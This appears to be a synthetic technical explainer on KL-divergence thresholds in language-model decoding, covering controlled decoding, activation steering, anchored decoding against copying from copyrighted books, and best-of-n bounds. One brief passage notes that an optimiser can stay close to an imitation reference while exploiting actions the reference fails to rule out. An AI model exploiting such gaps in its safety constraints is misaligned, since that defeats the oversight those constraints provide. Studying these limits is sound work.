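# KL-Divergence Thresholds in Decoding: Safety, Accuracy and Output Quality

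## Sampling from a language model and measuring a change to it

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary typically contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

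Developers who want different output can retrain the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers it learned from data. They can also keep the weights and change the probabilities just before each draw. This takes far less computation than retraining, and a developer can switch it off at any time. But if the change favours harmless or correct-looking text too strongly, the output may become stilted or wrong. Many methods therefore limit how far the changed probabilities may move from those of a reference model. They usually measure this movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the limit is called a KL threshold.

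### From scores to a sampled token

The model's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares drawing a token to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where each piece's length is proportional to its token's probability. In this comparison, changing the sampler changes the lengths of the pieces but not how the dart is thrown.

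Several standard settings do this. Temperature divides every score by a constant before the softmax; at a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so with k = 2, token c is removed and the others rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Aboulalaâ gives a reason for removing unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a response of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

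Ji and colleagues show that these settings all select, from a permitted set, the distribution that maximizes expected score minus a penalty for some unwanted property. A designer can replace the logits with another score, such as an estimate of how likely the response is to end up harmless. The penalty can be based on distance from a reference distribution.

The base model is the model whose sampling a developer modifies. The modified sampler, q, is the distribution that produces the output. The reference model, p, is the fixed point for measuring how far q has moved. Often p is the base model, but there are important exceptions.

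### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of q's probability divided by p's:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The result is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

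Suppose a model must answer a question with "yes" or "no". The reference p gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the modified sampler q gives each 0.5. The "yes" term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.29, and the "no" term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.80. Their sum is the KL divergence KL(q‖p), 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence from 0.51 to 0.37 nats, since KL(p||q) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5). With p fixed and q free to change, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls KL(p||q) the forward direction and KL(q||p) the reverse. Reverse KL discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains, while forward KL penalises q for giving too little probability to outputs that the reference supports.

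If the reference p answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while q always answers "yes", the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because q gives zero probability to an answer that p sometimes gives. If instead p never answers "no" and q does so once in a thousand times, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is about 0.001 nats.

Reverse KL therefore increases little when a sampler drops an output, but becomes infinite when it adds one that the reference would never produce. This suits safety methods, which mainly remove outputs. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the exact divergence for samplers that must obey a grammar. If a sampler bans some tokens and rescales the rest, the divergence at that step is −ln Z, where Z is the probability that the model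 had given to the permitted tokens. Any other distribution over the permitted tokens would diverge more from the model's. Removing token c from the three-token vocabulary gives a divergence of 0.036 nats, while banning tokens that hold 99% of the probability gives 4.6 nats.

The drawback of this leniency is that reverse KL can be small even when a sampler has lost all its variety. In the yes/no example, a sampler that gives the same answer every time has a reverse KL of only a tenth of a nat. People call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it can be small when q produces only the reference's most likely outputs.

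### From one token to a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses drawn from q gives the chain rule:

KL of the whole response = the expected sum, under q, of KL( q(next token | text so far) || p(next token | text so far) )

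Because the average is taken under q, each later divergence is weighted by how often q produces the text before it. In the yes/no example, the first token contributes 0.51 nats. Suppose that q matches p exactly after a "yes" but diverges from it by a further 1 nat after a "no". Since q answers "no" half the time, the total is 0.51 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.01 nats. The probability that p answers "no" does not affect the weight of the second term.

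Small per-token divergences add up over a response. Few readers would notice if an even choice between two tokens became a 66–34 one, a divergence of about 0.05 nats. If every token in a 200-token response diverges by that much, the whole response diverges by 200 × 0.05 = 10 nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a typical response from q is then about 22,000 times as probable under q as under p. At the same rate, a 2,000-token response would reach 100 nats. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to a token or to a response, and how long the response may be.

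Nobody can compute the response-level KL exactly for two real language models, because the sum would run over every possible text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways of estimating it from samples. The obvious method is to draw responses from q and average their log-ratios. This is right on average but noisy, and it can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. The paper's alternative uses the chain rule. It computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled response, then adds up these values. This estimate is also right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the first method.

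A decoding method with access to both next-token distributions can compute the same per-token terms during generation. It can therefore enforce a limit on the whole response, called a KL budget, by dividing the budget among the tokens.

### A price or a limit

A method moves q away from p to raise some score, such as estimated safety, and either a KL penalty or a KL threshold can limit how far it moves. With a KL penalty, the method maximises the expected score minus β times KL(q||p), so it stops where any further gain in score would be smaller than the added penalty. With a KL threshold, the method maximises the expected score among all samplers with KL(q||p) ≤ K, and it cannot exceed K however much doing so would raise the score.

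A KL penalty and a KL threshold are closely related. Under a penalty of β per nat, the best q is an exponential tilt of the reference: each probability is multiplied by e raised to the score divided by β, then all are rescaled to sum to one. In the yes/no example, if "no" scores 1 and "yes" scores 0, setting β to 0.455 multiplies the odds of "no" by 9. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which gives the earlier 50–50 sampler, at 0.51 nats. A threshold of 0.51 nats selects the same sampler. The multiplier for this threshold is 0.455, which is the gain in expected score per extra nat if the limit is loosened slightly.

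*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) writes the problem with a limit on divergence this way for language models, with a multiplier on the difference between the divergence and its limit. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) prove that limits and multipliers correspond in both directions. They measure divergence in how often a model's responses express each of several perspectives, not in the full distribution of responses, but the same reasoning applies. Every limit above zero that restrains the optimum has a matching positive multiplier, and a limit too loose to restrain it has a multiplier of zero. In the other direction, every multiplier yields the best distribution available at the resulting divergence, and raising the multiplier never raises the divergence.

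Each KL penalty coefficient has an equivalent threshold, but the choice between them matters because the equivalent value changes with the prompt, the score and the base model, as Dierking and colleagues note. With the coefficient fixed at 0.455, widening the score's range from 0–1 to 0–10 makes the sampler answer "no" practically every time and raises the divergence from 0.51 to 2.3 nats. Suppose instead that the score is unchanged but the prompt is one to which the reference answers "no" once in a thousand times. The same coefficient then gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats. A threshold of 0.51 nats would have given a divergence of 0.51 nats in both cases.

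In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Their theory recommended a KL penalty, but with a coefficient that would have made each training step very small, so they used a limit instead. *Trust-PCL* (2017) adds that a penalty coefficient has to adapt to the distribution of rewards. Its method lets the user set a limit, then searches for the coefficient that comes closest to meeting it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out that developers who train language models on scores learned from human feedback often adjust the penalty coefficient β during training to keep the divergence near a target. The penalty then works like a threshold, though it allows some overshoot, unlike a strict limit.

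A limit can apply to every situation the system might meet or only to the average across them. Schulman and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every situation, but that meant too many constraints to solve, so they limited the average. An average limit allows a large departure in one situation if departures in the others are small enough.

### Worst cases and surprisal

KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. Suppose a reference model produces a forbidden sentence once in a million responses, and a modified model q produces it once in a hundred while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The sentence is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

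Max-divergence detects the change. It is the largest log-ratio of q to p over all the outputs that q can produce, which here is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses it alongside KL divergence to define how far a generative model may stray from one that never saw a given copyrighted work. If the max-divergence is at most k nats, no output or set of outputs is more than eᵏ times as probable under q as under p. (The paper uses bits, so its factor is 2ᵏ.) *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) simplifies that paper's definition by keeping only max-divergence. The two measures are equal when a sampler only bans tokens and rescales the rest, because every surviving token's probability rises by the same factor, so the average log-ratio is also the largest.

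The surprisal of a text under a model is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. The forbidden sentence has a surprisal of 13.8 nats under p and 4.6 under q, and the difference of 9.2 is the log-ratio. KL divergence is therefore the average, over q's outputs, of surprisal under p minus surprisal under q.

Long, specific texts have very high surprisals. If a model gives each token of a particular 200-token passage a probability of 5%, the surprisal of the passage is about 600 nats. A sampler that always produced that passage would have a KL divergence of about 600 nats from the model.

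### What the reference model is there for

None of this arithmetic depends on why someone chose p. What a threshold protects depends on it entirely.

In one arrangement, developers trust the reference model for its quality. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an example, controlled decoding, which leaves a base model frozen and shifts its token probabilities towards a reward. The reward can be the log-likelihood that the finished response is safe. The base model is also the reference, and the designers keep the divergence from it small because they expect drift to damage the model's other abilities. But the reference itself may be quite unsafe. At a threshold of zero, the system returns the base model's output, including any harmful responses. Tightening the threshold as a precaution therefore limits how much the safety score can change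 the output.

In the other arrangement, developers trust the reference model for its safety. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to stop a model from reciting copyrighted books. The reference is a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and the base model is a stronger one that may have memorised protected works. The method keeps q within a KL threshold of the safe model and, within that limit, as close to the stronger model as it can. A threshold of zero now returns the safe model's output, which contains no memorised passages from books outside that model's training data but is less fluent and less well informed. Improving the output requires letting q move away from the safe model, which also leaves room for copying.

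How much safety a threshold provides depends on the reference it is measured against. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines systems whose reference imitates a trusted agent. An optimiser can stay close to the imitation and still exploit unusual actions that the imitation is not confident enough to rule out, even if the trusted agent would never take them.

The two arrangements also call for very different limits on divergence. In their work on controlled decoding, Mudgal et al. concentrate on divergences below 10 for a whole response, because above that the sampler shows clear signs of overfitting to its score. In their work on anchored decoding, He et al. try allowances from 0.1 to 20 per token over up to 200 tokens, which gives 20 to 4,000 for a full-length response. A budget of 100 per response is ten times the cut-off for controlled decoding but near the strict end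 of the range for anchored decoding.

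## Keeping each token within a KL threshold

Many next-token distributions satisfy any given KL threshold, so a designer who applies a threshold at each token also needs a rule for choosing among these distributions. When every token has a score, the usual rule is to choose the distribution within the threshold that has the highest expected score.

### The best distribution within a threshold

Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for token y, s(y) the token's score and K the threshold. The designer wants the q that makes Σ q(y) × s(y) as large as possible while KL(q||p) stays at or below K and the probabilities sum to one. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the two constraints into prices: β for each nat of divergence and ν for each unit of probability. At the optimum, no small change to any q(y) brings a gain above its price, so for every token

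s(y) − β × ( ln( q(y) / p(y) ) + 1 ) − ν = 0

Rearranging gives

q(y) = p(y) × e^(η × s(y)) / Z, where η = 1/β

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is an exponential tilt, the same form that is best under a KL penalty. However many tokens the vocabulary contains, only one number remains unknown: the strength η.

Raising the strength η never lowers the divergence, because the divergence rises at a rate of η times the variance of the scores under q, and a variance cannot be negative. A program can therefore find η by trial and error. It tries a value, computes the divergence, and then raises η if the result is below K or lowers it if the result is above K.

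Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the most likely token is also the one most likely to lead to a harmful response. The threshold is 0.1 nats. A search that repeatedly halves the interval between a strength that is too low and one that is too high begins like this:

| Strength η | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | KL (nats) | Mean score |
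|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.430 | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.547 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.711 |
| 1.5 | 0.344 | 0.492 | 0.164 | 0.133 | 0.659 |
| 1.25 | 0.385 | 0.461 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.631 |
| 1.29 (solution) | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.155 | 0.100 | 0.635 |

At the solution, the first token's probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.378, and the mean score rises from 0.48 to about 0.635. Tokens 2 and 3 have the same score, so the tilt leaves their ratio at three to one. A token with low probability under the reference does not become the most likely token just because it is safe.

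The first token still appears more than a third of the time. Removing it altogether would give a KL divergence of −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, so a threshold above that would not affect the solution.

Each extra nat also raises the mean score by less than the one before. For small thresholds, the gain in mean score is approximately the square root of 2 × K × the variance of the scores under p. Here the variance is 0.118 and the formula gives a gain of 0.153, close to the true 0.155. Doubling the threshold to 0.2 nats raises the mean score only to about 0.70, a gain 1.4 times as large. If all the tokens had the same score, the variance would be zero and no threshold would raise the mean.

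### Scoring a response before it is finished

The example assumes a score for each possible next token. But harmlessness is a property of a complete response, not of a single token such as "the". Controlled decoding gets its scores by predicting how the response will turn out. Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a partial response as the average reward that the finished response would receive if the base model wrote the rest. A separate model, called a prefix scorer, learns to estimate this value.

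The prefix scorer can be trained in two ways. In the simpler one, adapted from an earlier method called FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from each partial response. These targets are noisy because the same opening can lead to a good or bad ending. The other method, CD-Q, relies on the fact that the value of a partial response equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scorer learns to make its estimates satisfy this equation, and at the end of a response it learns the actual reward. CD-Q can also learn from responses that the base model did not write.

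During generation, the software multiplies each token's base probability by e^(λ × value) and rescales. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this tilt is the unique best choice at each token under a KL penalty. The strength λ stays the same throughout the response, so the divergence is close to zero at tokens where every option has a similar value and larger where the values differ. The researchers ran the method at several values of λ and measured the resulting divergence. To impose a threshold at each token, a developer could keep the same prefix scorer and search for a new λ at every token, as in the three-token example.

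The best tilt for each token is not necessarily the best for the whole response. Controlled decoding calculates a token's value as if the base model would write the rest of the response, but the modified sampler writes it. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while token B leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chances, depending on a later token. Both have a value of 0.5, so controlled decoding multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. But after token B, the sampler can still favour the later token that leads to a reward of 1. The best tilt of whole responses accounts for this by weighting each token by the average of e^(λ × reward) over its possible endings. With λ = 2, that average is 2.7 for A and 4.2 for B, so the odds of B over A rise by about half.

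The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, both as the base model and as the starting point for the prefix scorer. When the reward was the length of the response, tilting each token gave more reward for a given divergence than DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the model on comparisons between responses. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger model compared the outputs with the base model's. Tilting each token did little better than the other methods on this test, but choosing among blocks of several tokens did substantially better.

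Inaccurate scores may be part of the reason. Mudgal and colleagues tested the scorers on pairs of finished responses that people had ranked. The prefix scorers picked the preferred response about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from and 50% for guessing. Harmlessness is harder to measure exactly than length, and a KL threshold limits the effect of a poor score but does not improve the score.

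### Limiting the strength of activation steering

Activation steering changes the probabilities indirectly, by changing the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers each layer uses to represent the text so far. It adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations in one or more layers. Developers often compute this vector by running the model on contrasting examples, such as safe and unsafe answers, and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. They multiply the vector by a strength, α, before adding it.

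The steered distribution is still a tilt of the base model's, with the change in each token's logit acting as the score. But these scores depend on how all the later layers respond to the steering strength α, and nobody chooses them directly. No formula gives the α for a particular KL threshold, so developers have to run the model at different strengths to find it.

Steering a model too strongly can ruin its output. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B towards answering English questions in Italian. At a steering strength of 1, it answered a question about deserts sensibly, but at 4 it produced Italian words in a meaningless order.

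Scalena and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the steering strength at every token. Their method computes the next-token distribution without steering and again with steering at a strength of 2. It measures the KL divergence between the two over the most likely tokens only, then uses that number as the strength, up to a maximum of 2. Once the response is in Italian, steering barely changes the next-token probabilities, so the divergence and the strength fall towards zero. In the experiments, the strength dropped sharply after the first few tokens. In most cases, the method balanced the intended property and fluency better than the other steering schedules they compared, though they tested only one model.

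This rule uses KL divergence to set the strength, but it does not impose a KL threshold. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, turn the idea into a limit. Their system steers language-model agents with vectors computed from earlier successes and failures at similar tasks. It tests a fixed list of strengths and keeps the largest one that satisfies

KL( unsteered || steered ) ≤ ε

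where ε is the threshold. They describe the rule as a simplified version of the one by Scalena and colleagues, but the two respond to a large divergence in opposite ways. In the earlier rule, a large divergence means that the text does not yet have the desired property, and the strength goes up. In the later rule, it means that steering is distorting the output, and the strength comes down.

This rule limits forward KL, with the base model first, whereas the tilt in the three-token example limited reverse KL. The two are nearly equal for small changes, and the solution in that example diverges by about 0.10 nats in either direction. But forward KL increases only slightly when steering makes a rare token common, as in the yes/no example. If a token's probability rises from one in 10,000 to 10%, with the other tokens shrinking in proportion, KL(p||q) is about 0.10 nats and KL(q||p) is about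 0.60. The rule therefore suits a developer who trusts the base model's quality, but it would be a poor safeguard against a harmful token that the base model almost never produces.

Zhao and colleagues list strength testing as a separate stage, which takes about 130 milliseconds, compared with 71 for processing the prompt. Generation then only requires adding the vector at each token. A strength that passes the test at one point in the text may exceed the threshold at another, so keeping every token within the threshold would require testing at every token. The full system raised the Qwen3-8B model's average score across four sets of agent tasks from 30.6 to 36.3, a gain that reflects both the choice of vectors and the limit on their strength.

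*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations to bound the divergence caused by adding a vector of a given length. For short vectors, the logits change in proportion to the length and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so halving the length cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) penalizes KL(q||p) over the whole response. Changing the steering vectors also changes which texts the steered model tends to write, so estimates of the effect on the divergence are noisy. The method therefore uses an approximation that is easier to compute.

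### Anchored decoding: mixing a safe model with a stronger one

Controlled decoding and all the steering methods described above measure divergence from the base model. Anchored decoding measures it from the separate safe model, and He and colleagues call the stronger base model the risky model.

Let p be the safe model's next-token distribution and r the base model's. At each token, the method looks for the q that is as close as possible to r, as measured by KL(q||r), while keeping KL(q||p) within the allowance for that token. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

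q(y) = p(y)^(1−w) × r(y)^w / Z

A weight w of 0 gives the safe model's distribution and a weight of 1 gives the base model's. The formula is another exponential tilt, because it equals p(y) × e^(w × ln( r(y)/p(y) )) / Z. A token's score is the log of its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the safe model, and w is the strength. Unlike the strength in the three-token example, w never needs to exceed 1, because q already matches the base model there.

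Suppose the text so far is the opening of a famous novel. The base model gives the novel's next word a probability of 98%, while the safe model gives it 1%. For simplicity, treat all other words as a single alternative. The base model's distribution then has a KL divergence of 4.4 nats from the safe model's. If the threshold is 0.5 nats, the largest permitted weight on the base model is about 0.39, and the memorised word appears 22% of the time. An ordinary average with the same weight would give it a probability of 39%.

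If there is no allowance, the software uses the safe model. If the base model's divergence from the safe model is already within the allowance, it uses the base model unchanged. Otherwise it searches for a weight between 0 and 1 with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the divergence to choose the next weight to try. If that weight falls outside the range still under consideration, the software halves the range instead. The search runs for at most 20 rounds.

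The software applies settings such as temperature to both models before the search. The threshold therefore holds for the distribution that produces the text, but it limits divergence from the safe model with those settings applied.

### Sharing out the allowance

The user chooses an allowance k per token and a maximum length T, which together set a budget of K = k × T for the whole response. The simplest scheme would apply the limit k at every token. But the two models often agree, for example in the middle of a common phrase, and much of the allowance would then go to waste. Anchored decoding carries the unused part forward. Before token number t, the allowance is

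t × k − (divergence used so far) − (initial deduction)

or zero if this is negative.

The initial deduction, which He and colleagues call the prefix debt, depends on the prompt. For each token in the prompt, the software computes the log of the ratio of the base model's probability to the safe model's. It then averages the five largest positive values. A high average suggests that the base model was trained on the prompt and the safe model was not, so the software deducts more before the response begins.

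The table below shows an invented example with an allowance of 1 nat per token and a deduction of 1.5. The fifth and sixth tokens fall in a memorised passage, where using the base model unchanged would give a KL divergence of 4.4 nats per token.

| Token | Cost of using the base model unchanged | Allowance available | Divergence used | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
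| 3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The safe model alone chooses the first token. At tokens 2 to 4, the sampler uses the base model unchanged and saves part of the allowance. With the probabilities from the novel example, the sampler would then produce the memorised word at token 5 about 73% of the time and, if it did, the next memorised word at token 6 about 36% of the time. Carrying allowance forward improves ordinary text, but allowance saved at tokens that needed little of it can also allow copying later.

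He and colleagues recorded where the first copied words appeared in responses to prompts from copyrighted books. Most copying began near the start of the response, before much allowance could have built up. This is also why they apply the deduction at the beginning.

They tested whether divergence between the models indicates memorisation, using 180 prompts of each of three kinds: excerpts from copyrighted books, requests for biographies, and story prompts posted on Reddit after the base model's training data ended. The base model continued each prompt for 50 tokens. Its divergence from the safe model was generally higher for the book excerpts, and very high values were much more common. The story prompts are a useful control because their style resembles the books', but neither model could have memorised them.

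However, a base model may also diverge from the safe model because it has learned an obscure fact that the safe model has not, so divergence does not always indicate copying. When biography subjects were grouped by how often they appear in text, factual accuracy rose with the allowance in every group, but more slowly for obscure people than for well-known ones.

### Why the total stays within the budget

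The proof has two parts. The first shows that the total divergence used never exceeds the allowance released so far, whatever text the sampler produces. Let S be the total after t tokens and D the initial deduction. This part shows that S is at most t × k − D, or zero if that is negative.

The claim holds for the first token, because the sampler can use at most k − D on it, or nothing if the deduction is larger than k. Suppose the claim holds up to some token. If the next allowance is positive, it equals the new ceiling minus the amount already used, so the total can at most reach the ceiling. If the allowance is zero, the total does not change, and the ceiling never falls. The claim therefore holds after the next token in both cases. At the maximum length, the total is at most T × k − D, which is no more than K.

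The second part uses the chain rule to show that the KL divergence of the whole response is the average of these totals. Every total is at most K, so the average is also at most K. This bound satisfies near access-freeness, the copyright criterion of Vyas, Kakade and Barak, with KL as the measure of divergence.

The proof holds even if the deduction is a poor test for memorisation, since any deduction of zero or more leaves the total within K. It does not show that the method uses the budget in the best way. He and colleagues note that solving the problem one token at a time may miss the best distribution over whole responses, which would take too much computation to find.

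Because KL is an average, a particular response can still be more than eᴷ times as probable under q as under the safe model. The paper also gives a version that rules this out by limiting max-divergence. It caps each token's probability at eᵏ times the safe model's, where k is the current allowance, and scales up the base model's probabilities for the remaining tokens. In the novel example, an allowance of 0.5 nats would cap the memorised word at 1.6%, compared with 22% under the KL limit. A similar inductive proof shows that the max-divergence of the whole response stays within K.

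### Testing anchored decoding on copyrighted books

He and colleagues combined each of two safe models with each of three base models, making six pairs. The safe models were Comma 7B, with 7 billion parameters, and TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained. Both were trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The base models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout.

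The formula for q requires both models to assign probabilities to the same tokens, but only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary. For the other five pairs, the researchers converted each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. An English token is about four bytes long, so they allowed 800 bytes instead of 200 tokens. For these pairs, the allowances of 0.1 to 20 nats applied to each byte, so the same setting gave about four times as large a budget for the same amount of text.

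The copying test used passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with each model continuing a passage from the point where the prompt stopped. Six measures compared the continuation with the original:

- the share of outputs whose individual words overlap with the original's beyond a set level;
- the share whose longest sequence of words in the same order, allowing gaps, exceeds a set level;
- the longest unbroken run of copied words;
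- the longest unbroken run of copied characters;
- the total length of all copied runs of at least six words;
- the similarity between the sets of three-word phrases in the two texts.

The researchers converted each measure to a scale on which the base model scores 0% and the safe model 100%, then averaged the six. If the longest copied run averaged 20 words for the base model and 4 for the safe model, a method that reduced it to 8 would score 75% on that measure. They treated an average of 75% as strong protection. A score of 100% does not mean that no words match, because even the safe model's output shares some common phrases with the novels.

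The language model GPT-4.1 mini scored the same continuations for fluency from 1 to 5. For factuality, the models wrote biographies of 183 people. Software split each biography into claims and checked them against web search results. The factuality score was the share of claims that the results supported.

With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, anchored decoding met the 75% mark with a factuality of 0.53 and a fluency of 4.02, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for TinyComma alone. Across all six pairs, its factuality ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 and its fluency from 4.02 to 4.46, the best results among the methods that met the mark. These are the best scores from a range of allowances, selected after the copying results were known, so they show what the method can achieve when its allowance suits the task.

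How much the stronger model adds depends on the safe model. When the safe model is already fairly capable, most of the benefit is in knowledge rather than style. Pairing Comma 7B with Llama 3.1 raises its fluency only from 4.1 to 4.23, but its factuality from 0.16 to 0.52.

A sample biography of the South Korean singer IU shows the change. TinyComma alone described her as an American man, and an allowance of 0.1 nats per token did not correct this. At 0.5 nats, the text described her as an American woman. At 1 nat, it correctly described her as South Korean, and at 2 nats it was identical to the text from Llama 3.1.

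When prompted with the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, Llama 3.1 alone recited the next lines. Samples from anchored decoding did not recite them at allowances of 1 to 10 nats per token, but did at 15. At every allowance up to 10, the continuation began with a full stop, as TinyComma's own did, instead of the novel's next word. This would be expected if the initial deduction had used up most or all of the first token's allowance. Once the text had departed from the novel, the base model was less likely to continue reciting it, so that first token seems to be much of the reason the recitation did not occur in this case.

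He and colleagues also plotted how the sampler used its allowance during individual responses to book prompts. At 0.1 nats per token, it stayed close to the safe model for much of the opening. At 1.5, it saved allowance on easy tokens and used it where the models disagreed. At 3, the limit rarely had an effect, and q was almost the same as the base model's distribution.

### Which parts of the method matter

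The researchers changed or removed parts of the method, using TinyComma and Llama 3.1, and compared the trade-offs between copying and quality. One variant replaced the weighted mean with a switch that chose the base model when its divergence was within the allowance and the safe model otherwise. Another used the safe model for a fixed number of tokens, then the base model for the rest. Both did worse than the full method, which suggests that mixing the distributions helps beyond deciding when to use each model.

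Removing the initial deduction also made the trade-off worse. So did averaging over all the tokens in the prompt instead of the five with the largest log-ratios, because a few telling words can have little effect on a long average. Using the top one, three, five or seven tokens gave similar results, all better than no deduction.

Two variants that allocated the budget differently both gave a worse trade-off than the full method. One set a fixed limit at every token without carrying unused budget forward. The other made the entire budget available at the start, so the sampler used the base model until the budget ran out and the safe model after that. The second result fits the finding that copying tends to begin early, when this sampler has the most budget available.

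The max-divergence version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factuality. The worse factuality result makes sense for rare names and dates, because a safe model gives them very low probabilities, and a cap on every token keeps them low even when the base model correctly gives them high probabilities.

Outside fiction, anchored decoding still reduced copying effectively on 560 *New York Times* articles. With an allowance of 1.5 nats per token, its results were close to Llama 3.1's on question answering, news summaries and programming. In a smaller test of whether stories reused a novel's characters without copying its words, it gave the best balance between fluency and reuse. For that test, the researchers turned off the initial deduction, which they had designed for verbatim copying and found could harm fluency.

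Running a second model adds little computation when that model is small. TinyComma adds about 2.6% to the arithmetic that Llama 3.1 performs for each token, but generation was about 1.1 times slower. The extra time went mainly to moving data and combining the two distributions.

The byte-level version was about 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds for Llama 3.1 alone. Most of that delay came from computing the initial deduction, which requires byte probabilities at every position in the prompt. Without the deduction, the first byte took 0.19 seconds and generation was 1.2 times slower. He and colleagues suggest leaving it out when speed matters, since its benefit was consistent but small.

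## Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-n draws n complete responses from a model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Unlike the methods described so far, it does not change the probabilities of individual tokens. Here p is the model's distribution over complete responses, and q is the distribution of the returned responses. Best-of-n does not compute a KL divergence, but the choice of n limits how far q can diverge from p.

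### Why n limits the max-divergence

The sampler can return a response y only if y is among the n draws. Each draw has probability p(y) of being y. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The probability that y appears among the draws is therefore at most n × p(y), and so

q(y) ≤ n × p(y)

for every response y. Taking logarithms, no log-ratio of q to p exceeds ln n. The max-divergence is therefore at most ln n, and so is the KL divergence, which is an average of these log-ratios.

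Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, emphasises that this proof holds however the software chooses among the draws, whether by a reward model, a majority vote, a coin toss or a score designed by an attacker. Small numerical errors do not affect the limit either. It still held when Vijayavallabh rescored the same candidates on different hardware or at a different numerical precision, which changed the selected response for 5.6% to 8.6% of prompts at n = 64.

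Summing the inequality over a set of responses shows that no set becomes more than n times as probable. If the model produces a forbidden sentence once in a million responses, best-of-64 produces it at most 64 times in a million, even if the score favours that sentence above all others. In that worst case, a sentence with probability p under the model has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ under best-of-n, which is very close to n × p when p is small, so no factor lower than n holds for every score.

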